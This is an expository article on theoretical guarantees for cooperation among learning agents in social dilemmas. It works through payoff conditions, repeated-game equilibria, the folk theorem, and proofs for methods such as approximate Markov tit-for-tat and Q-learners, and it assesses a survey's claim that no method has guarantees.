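# Theoretical Guarantees for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas

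## What is a social dilemma, and what would it mean to guarantee cooperation?

In a social dilemma, each party is tempted to defect, even though everyone would rather all cooperate than all defect. Pollution is a standard example. Each country saves money by leaving the clean-up to the others, but if every country does so, all end up worse off than if all had paid. Economists, biologists and psychologists have worked on such problems for decades. Computer scientists joined them when they began to build software agents that learn from experience alongside other learning agents.

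In experiments, such agents do sometimes learn to cooperate. But experiments cover only the partners, payoffs and running times that were tested, and anything beyond those requires a theorem. In *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, a survey of work on AI and cooperation, Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the methods they covered comes with a theoretical guarantee. To judge that claim, we first need a few definitions that establish what would count as a guarantee.

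### Four payoffs

The simplest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four numbers describe it. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave the list of conditions that much later work on learning agents has taken over:

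- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: cooperating together beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: the pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The condition T > R is usually called greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. The condition P > S is called fear, because a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S, using the terms only for these payoff differences and not for players' states of mind. Payoffs can also differ between the two players, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each.

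Three classic games differ in which of the two motives they involve. The first three rows below use the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Where neither player gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Hawk-dove (also "chicken") | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
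| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |

In a stag hunt, nobody wants to exploit a cooperator, so the only obstacle is fear that the other player will defect. Players cooperate if each expects the other to. In hawk-dove, the obstacle is greed, because a player would like to exploit a cooperator but would rather give way to a defector than have both defect. The prisoner's dilemma combines greed and fear, and is the hardest of the three.

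Most of the arithmetic from here on uses the donation game, in the last row. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each give up 1 and receive 3, so R = 2. Two defectors each get P = 0. A defector facing a cooperator gets T = 3, and the cooperator gets S = −1. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2; against a defector, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting is better by 1, the cost saved, whatever the partner does, so it is called a dominant move. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own payoff therefore has no reason to cooperate.

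### Equilibrium and repetition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. The last column of the table lists the equilibria in which players do not randomize. The single-round donation game has only one, mutual defection, so getting selfish players to cooperate requires changing the game. The most natural change is to let the same two players meet again.

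Repeating the game a fixed number of times does not help if both players know the number. Suppose they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both defect in it. Cooperating in round 99 therefore cannot bring cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To avoid this, the end has to be uncertain. Let δ, the discount factor, be the chance that play continues after each round. δ can also be read as the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one. (Biologists often write w for this number and computer scientists γ.) The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. Two players who always cooperate in the donation game then each expect a total payoff of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), or 20.

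A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history. The well-known ones need only the moves from the last round. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and each pair gives the player's own last move, then the partner's.

| Strategy | First move | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
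| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C with probability q | C | C with probability q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. The table shows the version that remembers only one round, in which the player also starts defecting after its own accidental defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes forgives a defection, and a classic choice for the probability is 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in the example. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. Always-cooperate also matters below, but it is simple enough to leave out of the table.

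These rules respond differently to mistakes. Between two grim-trigger players, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Between two tit-for-tat players, it leads each to punish the other in turn. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) puts their average payoff over a long run with occasional errors at (R + S + T + P)/4. In the donation game that is 1 per round, half the payoff from mutual cooperation. After an accidental defection, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating.

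Mistakes also expose a weakness in Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player would want to leave the path that play actually follows. A threat can keep players on that path even if nobody would want to carry it out. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies must be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players with δ = 0.9 defects by mistake. If the other retaliates as the rule requires, it gets (3 − δ)/(1 − δ²), about 11, from the resulting feud. If it keeps cooperating, it gets 20. So tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium here but is not subgame perfect. Grim trigger is subgame perfect, because once both players defect forever, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Win-stay, lose-shift is also subgame perfect if δ is at least 1/2, because a defector gains 1 today and loses 2 in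 the next round, when both defect, before cooperation resumes.

### Learning

Equilibrium analysis assumes that players have already settled on their strategies and does not explain how they reached them. Explaining that requires a learning rule, which specifies how a player's strategy changes with experience. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge distinguish three families of learning rules in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*. In evolutionary learning, strategies that earn more become more common in a population. In best-response learning, a player forms a view of what the others do and plays the best response to it. Most AI research on cooperation uses the third family, reinforcement learning.

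A reinforcement learner observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions in each state) so as to raise the discounted sum of future rewards. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves one entry a little way towards what it has just experienced:

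$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The step size α sets how far the entry moves, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Suppose the state in the donation game is last round's pair of moves, every entry starts at zero and α = 0.1. When an agent tries cooperating after mutual defection, its estimate for cooperating in that state falls to −0.1 if the partner defects and rises to +0.2 if the partner cooperates. What the agent learns about cooperation therefore depends on what its partner, which is also learning, does at the time.

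That dependence is the main obstacle to proofs. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single agent if there are finitely many states and actions and the step size meets certain conditions. The proof assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, which is no longer true once the environment includes a second learner.

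Policy-gradient methods use adjustable numbers instead of the table. These numbers define the policy, and the method changes them in the direction that raises expected reward. In the single-round donation game, if a player cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability q, the player's expected payoff is 3q − p. The slope of this payoff in p is −1 for every q, so two learners that follow it exactly both lower their probability of cooperating to 0. Each step would raise a learner's expected payoff if the partner's probability stayed fixed.

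Outside textbook games, cooperating is seldom a single move. A *sequential social dilemma* is a social dilemma that agents play over many steps in an environment whose state changes, so that cooperation is a whole policy. To define one, Leibo and colleagues take two separate sets of policies, cooperative and defecting, let a policy from each set play against itself and against the other, and record the long-run payoffs as R, P, T and S. The game qualifies if, from some state, these numbers satisfy the four conditions above. Somebody has to decide which policies belong in which set. In a game where agents gather apples and can knock each other out with a beam, for instance, the researchers sorted policies by how often they fired. A policy that falls between the two thresholds counts as neither cooperative nor defecting, and any theorem about "cooperation" in such a game depends on where the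 thresholds lie. With more than two players, greed and fear depend on how many of the others cooperate: in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, fear means that defecting pays more when few others cooperate and greed that it pays more when many do. (Mu and colleagues attach the two labels the other way round.)

### Five grades of guarantee

Anyone can guarantee cooperation by programming both players to cooperate no matter what. A theorem is more interesting the less it assumes about the partner, what the players know, and how long they have. It also matters what the theorem establishes, so the grades below separate five things people may mean by a guarantee.

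| Guarantee | What the proof establishes | Assumed about the partner | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | some equilibrium of the game is cooperative | already plays its part in that equilibrium | both know the payoffs and observe past moves | play must be likely enough to continue; no time for learning is needed |
| Stability | learners already near cooperation return to it after a small disturbance | uses a known learning rule and is also near cooperation | enough for learners to react to the disturbance | long enough to recover |
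| Convergence | learners reach cooperation from a stated set of starting points | uses a known learning rule and starts inside the set | whatever the rule takes as input, such as last round's moves | often unlimited, unless the proof includes a rate |
| Selection | cooperation, and not another equilibrium, is where play ends up or spends most of its time | comes from a known list of strategies, with known rates of error or mutation | payoffs must affect which strategies spread | the very long run |
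| Robustness | a bound on what an agent can lose to partners who do not follow the same method | nothing | enough to notice exploitation | the proof must state how the bound grows with the length of play |

The easiest guarantee to establish is that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Two tit-for-tat players in the donation game earn 2/(1 − δ) each. A player who switches to always-defect gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so switching gains nothing if δ is at least 1/3, and no other deviation does better. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that there are many equilibria of both kinds when δ is high enough. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four types of symmetric equilibrium even among strategies with one-round memory: both players cooperate, both defect, they alternate,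 or they use "equalizers", which fix the partner's payoff whatever the partner does.

Small changes in a population can undo an equilibrium. Suppose a large population plays tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9, and people occasionally copy whoever earns more. A few players start to cooperate unconditionally. While everyone cooperates, they earn exactly what tit-for-tat players earn, so they face no disadvantage and their share may grow by chance. Once fewer than 1/(3δ) of the population, about 37%, still use tit-for-tat, a single always-defect player earns more than everyone else, and always-defect spreads. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. They explain that when play is likely enough to continue and any strategy can appear, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly.

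A stability theorem therefore has to specify which disturbances it covers. If the only possible intruder is always-defect, tit-for-tat is stable whenever δ exceeds 1/3. Small changes in the rules of play can matter as much as which intruders are possible. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that when players move simultaneously, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable (it out-earns any sufficiently rare newcomer) if b/c is large enough and errors are rare. If players take turns and sometimes err, no cooperative strategy with one-round memory is evolutionarily stable.

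Now keep the population of tit-for-tat and always-defect players, where cooperation is stable, and ask how far from full cooperation it can start. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the payoffs. Tit-for-tat earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) against itself and −c against always-defect, which earns b against tit-for-tat and 0 against itself. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat does better on average only if its share of the population exceeds (1 − δ)/(2δ). For δ = 0.9 this is 1/18, so a small group of reciprocators is enough. For δ = 0.4 it is 3/4. Cooperation is stable in both cases, but in the second a population that starts half and half ends in universal defection. The set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction, and proving stability tells one only that the basin is not empty around the outcome itself. (Incidentally, these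 payoffs have the structure of a stag hunt. Enough repetition removes the greed from the donation game and leaves the fear.)

A convergence theorem describes a set of starting points from which learners reach cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves one for two Q-learners that share a single table and remember one round. The learners begin by always defecting and end up playing win-stay, lose-shift, provided their initial estimates meet precise conditions for optimism. For learners that never explore, in the donation game with γ = 0.9, these conditions include starting the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection between 0 and about 9.5, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between about 9.5 and 20. If the first estimate starts below 0 instead, the learners never try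 cooperating, because defecting earns them 0 every round and its estimate settles at 0, which is still higher than the estimate for cooperating. Convergence therefore holds from the stated set, but selection fails, because the same algorithm in the same game can end in full cooperation or in none, depending on the initial estimates the programmer chose.

Proving that a strategy is selected requires showing that the long-run outcome does not depend on where the population starts. Imhof and colleagues did this for a population in which strategies reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, offspring occasionally mutate to another strategy, and players sometimes err. They count a strategy as selected if, when mutations are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time playing that strategy as its size grows. Among always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, they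 found that win-stay, lose-shift is selected whenever b/c exceeds 2. At b = 3 and c = 1, in a population of 10,000, its long-run share was 1.0000. The result depends on which strategies are available. Tit-for-tat is selected when the only alternative is always-defect, but if always-cooperate is also available, the population settles on always-defect.

Even so, the winner is easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round, because it switches to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. It loses 1 each time, an average of 1/2 per round for as long as play lasts, and the defector gains 3/2. This hardly matters in a population where such partners have almost died out, but it would matter a good deal to someone deploying a single agent among partners whose strategies are unknown.

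Tit-for-tat, by contrast, cooperates once at the start and, without errors, after that only in return for a cooperative move that has already brought it 3. Its total payoff therefore never falls below −1, whoever the partner is and however long they play. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift have weaker protection, because the features that let them recover from mistakes also let a persistent defector exploit them. With δ = 0.9, a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one defection in three expects to lose 4 in total against always-defect, and a win-stay, lose-shift player expects to lose about 5.3.

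A strategy can therefore be robust without meeting the other guarantees. Tit-for-tat has a very good bound, but the process that Imhof and colleagues studied does not select it once always-cooperate is available. Always-defect has the best bound of all, since it can never finish below 0, but it never cooperates.

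## Is it true that no existing method has a guarantee?

In their survey's list of directions for future research, Mu and colleagues write that the methods they covered look promising in experiments but that "none offers theoretical guarantees". They call for a framework that would explain the existing findings precisely and guide the design of better methods. They add that single-shot and sequential dilemmas need separate treatment because the conditions that sustain cooperation differ between the two. Most work on groups that mix people and machines is experimental. The exceptions use evolutionary game theory and leave out people's bias against machines, so Mu and colleagues judge that these studies cannot accurately predict how cooperation develops in such groups.

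The claim covers only the methods in the survey. The theorems on win-stay, lose-shift described above do not contradict it, because the survey's tables of methods include neither the evolving populations nor the Q-learners with a shared Q-table that those theorems cover. But the tables do include other methods with theorems, most clearly a version of tit-for-tat for sequential dilemmas.

### Tit-for-tat in a sequential dilemma

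In the donation game, tit-for-tat only has to notice a defection and copy it. But in a sequential dilemma, a single action such as a step to the left may belong to either a cooperative or a defecting policy. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) avoids this problem by measuring defection in payoffs instead of actions. It calls the resulting strategy approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

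The agent starts with two policies. The cooperative policy is its half of a pair that maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs. The defecting policy is its half of an equilibrium that is worse for the partner. The agent also needs the function Q₂(s, a), which gives the partner's expected discounted payoff if it takes action a in state s and both players cooperate from then on. It then plays as follows:

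1. It begins in a cooperative phase and follows the cooperative policy.
2. After each action a by the partner, it computes the partner's gain, d = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a′), where a′ is the action that the partner's cooperative policy prescribes.
3. If d is above 0, it switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times d, where α is a number above 1 set by the designer.
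4. It then returns to the cooperative phase, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Let d* be the largest gain that any single action can bring the partner in any state. Let V_CC(s) be the partner's expected payoff from state s if both players always cooperate, and V_DD(s) its payoff if both always defect. The theorem requires that, in every state,

$$V_{CC}(s) - V_{DD}(s) > \frac{d^*}{\delta}$$

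If this holds, a partner who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating throughout every cooperative phase and defecting during punishments. If play starts in a cooperative phase and nobody makes a mistake, the two cooperate forever.

The proof needs to check only single departures from this behaviour, because if the partner can't gain from a single departure, it can't gain from several. During a punishment, the partner can't gain by departing, since Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that defecting is the best reply to a punishment of any length. During a cooperative phase, the partner gains at most d* by departing. The punishment starts one step later, so the partner's loss from it is multiplied by δ. By the condition above, the loss from permanent punishment would exceed the gain even after this discount. Payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing, so a long enough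 finite punishment also works.

In the donation game, a single defection gains only the cost saved, so d* = 1. The condition becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 1/δ, which holds when δ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for ordinary tit-for-tat. With δ = 0.9, one round of punishment is enough, because losing 2 in the next round costs 1.8 today. With δ = 0.4 it costs only 0.8, so the punishment has to last two rounds. (This also means that α must be at least 1/δ. If α were 1.5 in the second case, the agent would stop after one round and defecting would pay.)

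The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the partner's actions and knows both policies and the payoff function exactly. If the game has several cooperative pairs of policies, players must be able to mix them freely, and every pair must divide the total payoff in the same way. Otherwise the players also have to agree on how to cooperate, which is a separate problem.

The assumption that nobody makes a mistake matters a lot. Suppose two such agents play the donation game with one-round punishments, and one defects by accident. The other punishes it in the next round. The first agent is still in its cooperative phase, so it counts the punishment as a defection and punishes in turn. The two then keep alternating defections, as a pair of tit-for-tat players would after the same mistake, and average 1 per round instead of 2. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a partner that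 knows when a punishment is under way.

The agent also lacks tit-for-tat's protection against a persistent defector. With δ = 0.9 and one-round punishments, it cooperates every second round against always-defect, and its expected loss is about 5.3, the same as for win-stay, lose-shift. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that this exploitation never stops in an endless game, and they suggest raising α after each punishment. If each punishment lasted twice as long as the one before, the number of exploited rounds would grow only logarithmically with the length of play.

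In practice, the agent's two policies have to be learned. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained them by having two learners play each other, once with selfish rewards and once with each learner receiving the sum of both rewards. The usual single-agent convergence proofs cover training with summed rewards, which amounts to one learner controlling both players, but not training with selfish rewards. To estimate the partner's gain, the agent simulates the game forward from the partner's actual action and from the prescribed one. It punishes only when the accumulated gain passes a threshold, which makes it less sensitive to errors in these estimates. The theorem does not cover this approximate version, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

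The main test was Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid in which a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. When paired with each other, two cooperative policies earned 68 each per game, two selfish policies earned 2, and two approximate tit-for-tat agents earned 63. Against a selfish partner, the tit-for-tat agent scored −14 and the cooperative policy scored −56. A version of grim trigger that treated every unexpected action as a defection earned only 2 against itself, so it mattered that the tit-for-tat agents measured payoffs instead of actions.

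This is an existence guarantee on the five-grade scale. If the conditions hold for both players, two of these agents form a cooperative Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not cover how a partner would find its best reply. In Coins, a selfish learner learned to cooperate when Lerer and Peysakhovich paired it with a fixed approximate tit-for-tat agent. But when they had two selfish policy-gradient learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, cooperation emerged reliably only after they lowered the temptation so far that the game was no longer a dilemma.

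### The best size for a team

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), one of the surveyed papers, offers something weaker than the proof Mu and colleagues themselves credit it with. They write that it found the optimal team size and proved it both theoretically and experimentally. In the paper's model, each agent learns separately but receives the average of its team's rewards instead of its own.

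Their first theorem concerns actions that are useful but bring no reward by themselves, such as cleaning a river so that apples can grow. An agent on its own earns nothing while it cleans, but an agent in a team earns a share of any reward a teammate is collecting at that moment. If each teammate is somewhere else with probability ζ, the chance that at least one is collecting is 1 − ζⁿ⁻¹ in a team of n. With ζ = 1/2, that is 50% for a team of two and about 88% for a team of four. The theorem establishes only that larger teams make such a reward more likely in at least one environment, not in every environment. The agent's share of each reward also shrinks as the team grows.

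The second theorem supports the opposite conclusion. As a team grows, its average reward varies less, and Radke and colleagues conclude that the information this reward carries about the agents' actions falls to 0. The proof has a gap. Its final expression for the information is ½ log(2πσ²) + ½, which falls without limit as the variance σ² shrinks, instead of approaching 0.

A simpler argument still supports the practical point, at least when teammates act independently. One agent's choice changes the team's average in proportion to 1/n, while variation in its teammates' behaviour changes it in proportion to 1/√n. The agent's own effect is therefore harder to detect in larger teams, and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to n. In the donation game, cooperating with a teammate raises an agent's reward by 2/n, which is 1 in a team of two and about 0.07 in a team of 30.

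If very small teams and very large teams both learn badly, some size in between must be best. Radke and colleagues do not calculate that size, which depends on the minimum information a learner needs in a given environment. They leave measuring that minimum to future work. They also state that their agents may fail to reach the best joint policy even with unlimited computation.

Their experiments fit the general picture. In one, 30 agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. The agents learned to defect when they had no teammates and to cooperate when each had one, even though they met that teammate in only 3% of their games. When all 30 were on one team, they behaved more or less at random and earned about 2 per round, half of what full cooperation pays.

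This result does not reach any of the five grades, but it helps explain an experimental finding, which is half of what Mu and colleagues want from a theory.

### The other families

Several other methods in the survey have theorems. For formal contracts, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proved that every subgame perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if the players can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and observe the whole state. (The survey's text credits this work correctly, but its table cites a different paper.) In opponent shaping, an agent tries to steer what its partner learns. One such method, Stable Opponent Shaping, has a proof that learners close enough to a stable resting point converge to it, whether or not that point is cooperative.

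The survey also recommends *zero-determinant strategies* for playing with people. Such a strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does. In the donation game, for example, a player can ensure that it earns exactly twice as much as its partner. The partner then does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.1 per round and the player about 2.3. Since the two payoffs in this game never add up to less than 0, the player's long-run average payoff cannot fall below 0 against anyone. This is a robustness guarantee, but the player cooperates in only five rounds out of seven, even with a partner who always cooperates.

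Some of the surveyed work on people and machines derives where a population ends up. Mu and colleagues describe one evolutionary model in which machines that always cooperate make little difference in a prisoner's dilemma but help cooperation spread in a stag hunt.

The table sets these results against the five grades. A dash means that the theorems discussed here do not reach that grade.

| Family | What the theorems establish | Existence | Stability | Convergence | Selection | Robustness |
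|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rewards (shared team rewards) | larger teams can make useful actions pay more often | – | – | – | – | – |
| Payments and contracts | with enough contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium is optimal | yes | – | – | in part: players must reach such an equilibrium | – |
| Conditional policies (approximate Markov tit-for-tat) | cooperating is the partner's best reply | yes | – | – | – | in part: losses are limited but recur |
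| Opponent shaping (Stable Opponent Shaping) | learners settle at a nearby stable point | – | in part: only where cooperation is such a point | – | – | – |
| Human-machine methods | some strategies fix how payoffs relate; some models predict how populations change | – | – | in part: in models without human bias | – | yes, for strategies that claim the larger share |

Mu and colleagues' claim that no existing method has a guarantee is too strong. Two of the five families have existence proofs, and others have at least partial proofs of stability or robustness. But the claim is right about the guarantees that a designer would probably want most. Nothing in the table shows that the agents people actually build, which use neural networks and face unfamiliar partners, will learn to cooperate from an ordinary starting point. The methods lack a common set of assumptions. The survey notes that few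 papers compare one mechanism for cooperation with another, because each assumes something different about what the agents know. These differences also make a unified theory hard.

In a survey of learning in dilemmas, also from 2024, Fatima and colleagues describe more accurately what has been proved. They report that basic learning rules are mostly not enough by themselves, but that many theoretical and experimental papers have obtained mutual cooperation by adding a supporting mechanism. One of their examples is a 1998 theorem by Karandikar and colleagues about players who judge each payoff against an aspiration level. A player repeats its last move if the payoff met its aspiration and otherwise may switch, and the aspiration adjusts with experience. Suppose both players in the donation game currently aspire to 1. Mutual defection gives both players 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1, all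 below that aspiration. Only mutual cooperation, at 2 each, satisfies both, so play keeps shifting until they reach it. Karandikar and colleagues proved that, for suitable speeds of adjustment, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. That amounts to a selection guarantee for two players who follow the same rule, a higher grade than any family in the table fully reaches.

Fatima and colleagues also make clear how narrow such results are. Each study fixes a few parameters, such as the payoffs, what the players know and how they meet, and different choices have often led to apparently contradictory findings. Fatima and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that resolves social dilemmas in general. Even working out which networks of players favour cooperation is computationally hard, which is one reason researchers keep to special cases.

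## Why does repeated play not already guarantee cooperation?

The oldest and best understood of these special cases is two players who meet repeatedly. The folk theorem establishes that they can sustain cooperation if they are patient. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), Aumann wrote that "Repetition Enables Cooperation", meaning that repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

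### The theorem

A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if some pattern of moves gives the players those payoffs on average. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the donation game it is 0, because a player can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting, and the partner can prevent anything higher by doing the same. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, every feasible combination that gives each player more than their minimax payoff is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

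Fudenberg and Maskin's proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) takes a few lines. The players follow a pattern of moves that produces the desired payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. A player who departs gains once but loses in every later round, so nobody departs if δ is close enough to 1.

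Punishing forever may also hurt the punishers, who would then have no reason to go through with it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat, in which everyone plays a one-shot equilibrium for the rest of the game after any player deviates. The threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to leave that equilibrium, but it supports only payoffs that are higher for every player than those of the one-shot equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin removed this restriction for two players by making the punishment temporary. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition that lets players reward those who carried out a punishment.

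In an example from Aumann's lecture, Rowena chooses between splitting money evenly with Colin, 10 each, and taking 100 while he gets 1. Colin can cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. In a single round, Rowena takes the 100. Friedman's threat to return to the one-shot equilibrium does not deter her, because she prefers that outcome. If Colin instead threatens to cancel every later division, taking the 100 gains her 90 once and loses her 10 in each later round, so she does at least as well by splitting evenly if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9. But cancelling costs Colin 1 per round, so Rowena may not believe him. In the subgame perfect version, he cancels only until she has lost what she gained, and if he fails to cancel, she punishes him by taking the 100.

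In the donation game, mutual defection gives both players their minimax payoff, so no available threat is harsher than Friedman's. The grim trigger strategy carries out this threat.

### How patient the players must be

If two grim-trigger players cooperate, each gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once. The partner then defects forever, and the best reply is to defect as well, which brings P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

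$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

In the donation game, T − R is c and T − P is b, so the threshold is c/b, or 1/3 in the example. At δ = 1/3, cooperating and defecting both give a total discounted payoff of 3. No other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in every round at a lower δ, because no partner can push a defector's payoff below P in any round.

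The set of equilibria can change abruptly at the threshold. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of δ = 1/2. For any lower δ, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but at 1/2 there are many others.

Win-stay, lose-shift needs more patience, because it punishes for only one round. A player who defects once gains T − R today and loses R − P tomorrow, and then cooperation resumes. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

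$$T-R \;\le\; \delta\,(R-P), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

In the donation game this is c/(b − c), or 1/2 in the example. A player who defects each time cooperation resumes faces the same trade-off every two rounds, so the condition applies to repeated defection too. Bertrand and colleagues need essentially the same inequality for win-stay, lose-shift to be a resting point of their Q-learners.

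| Benefit b (with c = 1) | Grim trigger: c/b | Win-stay, lose-shift: c/(b − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 (impossible) |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 (impossible) |

At b = 2c the second threshold reaches 1, which δ cannot meet because it is always below 1. A defection then gains 1 today and loses 1 tomorrow, when it is worth less. (In Imhof and colleagues' evolving populations, win-stay, lose-shift likewise prevailed only when b/c exceeded 2.) A longer punishment would help. If both players defected for two rounds before resuming cooperation, the condition at b = 2c would be δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.62. Still longer punishments lower the threshold towards grim trigger's 1/2, but they also increase the payoff lost after every accidental defection.

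### Too many equilibria

A high enough δ guarantees only that cooperation is one equilibrium among many. Always-defect is an equilibrium for every δ, and requiring threats to be credible doesn't rule it out, because it is also subgame perfect.

The range of possible payoffs is also wide. In the donation game with patient players, an equilibrium can give both players 2 per round, or both almost nothing. It can also give nearly 0 to a player who always cooperates and nearly 8/3 to the other, who cooperates in slightly more than one round in three.

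Equilibrium play can even look like exploitation for a long time. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose Ann defects and Bob cooperates for ten rounds, after which both cooperate. Any departure from this plan leads both to defect forever. Discounted to the present, Bob loses about 6.5 over the first ten rounds and gains about 7.0 from the rest, so following the plan is worth about 0.5 to him, while refusing is worth 0. The plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved more generally that almost any behavior over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with perfect equilibrium. This is a serious weakness in a theory meant to explain experiments, because hardly any experiment could contradict it.

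Making the model more realistic does not by itself narrow the range of equilibrium payoffs. Suppose the number of rounds is fixed and known, but each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational in some particular way, such as being committed to tit-for-tat. In the early 1980s, economists including Kreps and Milgrom proposed that such doubts could explain cooperation in games with a known end. But Fudenberg and Maskin found that the outcome depends on which kind of irrationality the players suspect. By varying the kind, while keeping its probability as small as they liked, they could recover the whole range of equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game.

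The problem is still open four decades later. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the folk theorem "gives no guidance as to which one is chosen". *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition alongside reputation, mediators and contracts. Players can provably reach cooperative payoffs in subgame perfect equilibrium under each of these four mechanisms, yet language models cooperated far more under some than under others.

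### Mistakes and noisy signals

The thresholds above assume that players never make mistakes. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, two grim-trigger players cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before an accidental defection ends cooperation for good. With δ = 0.99, each can expect a total payoff of about 68, compared with 198 if both kept cooperating through the mistakes. The loss is larger for more patient players, because they have more future cooperation to lose.

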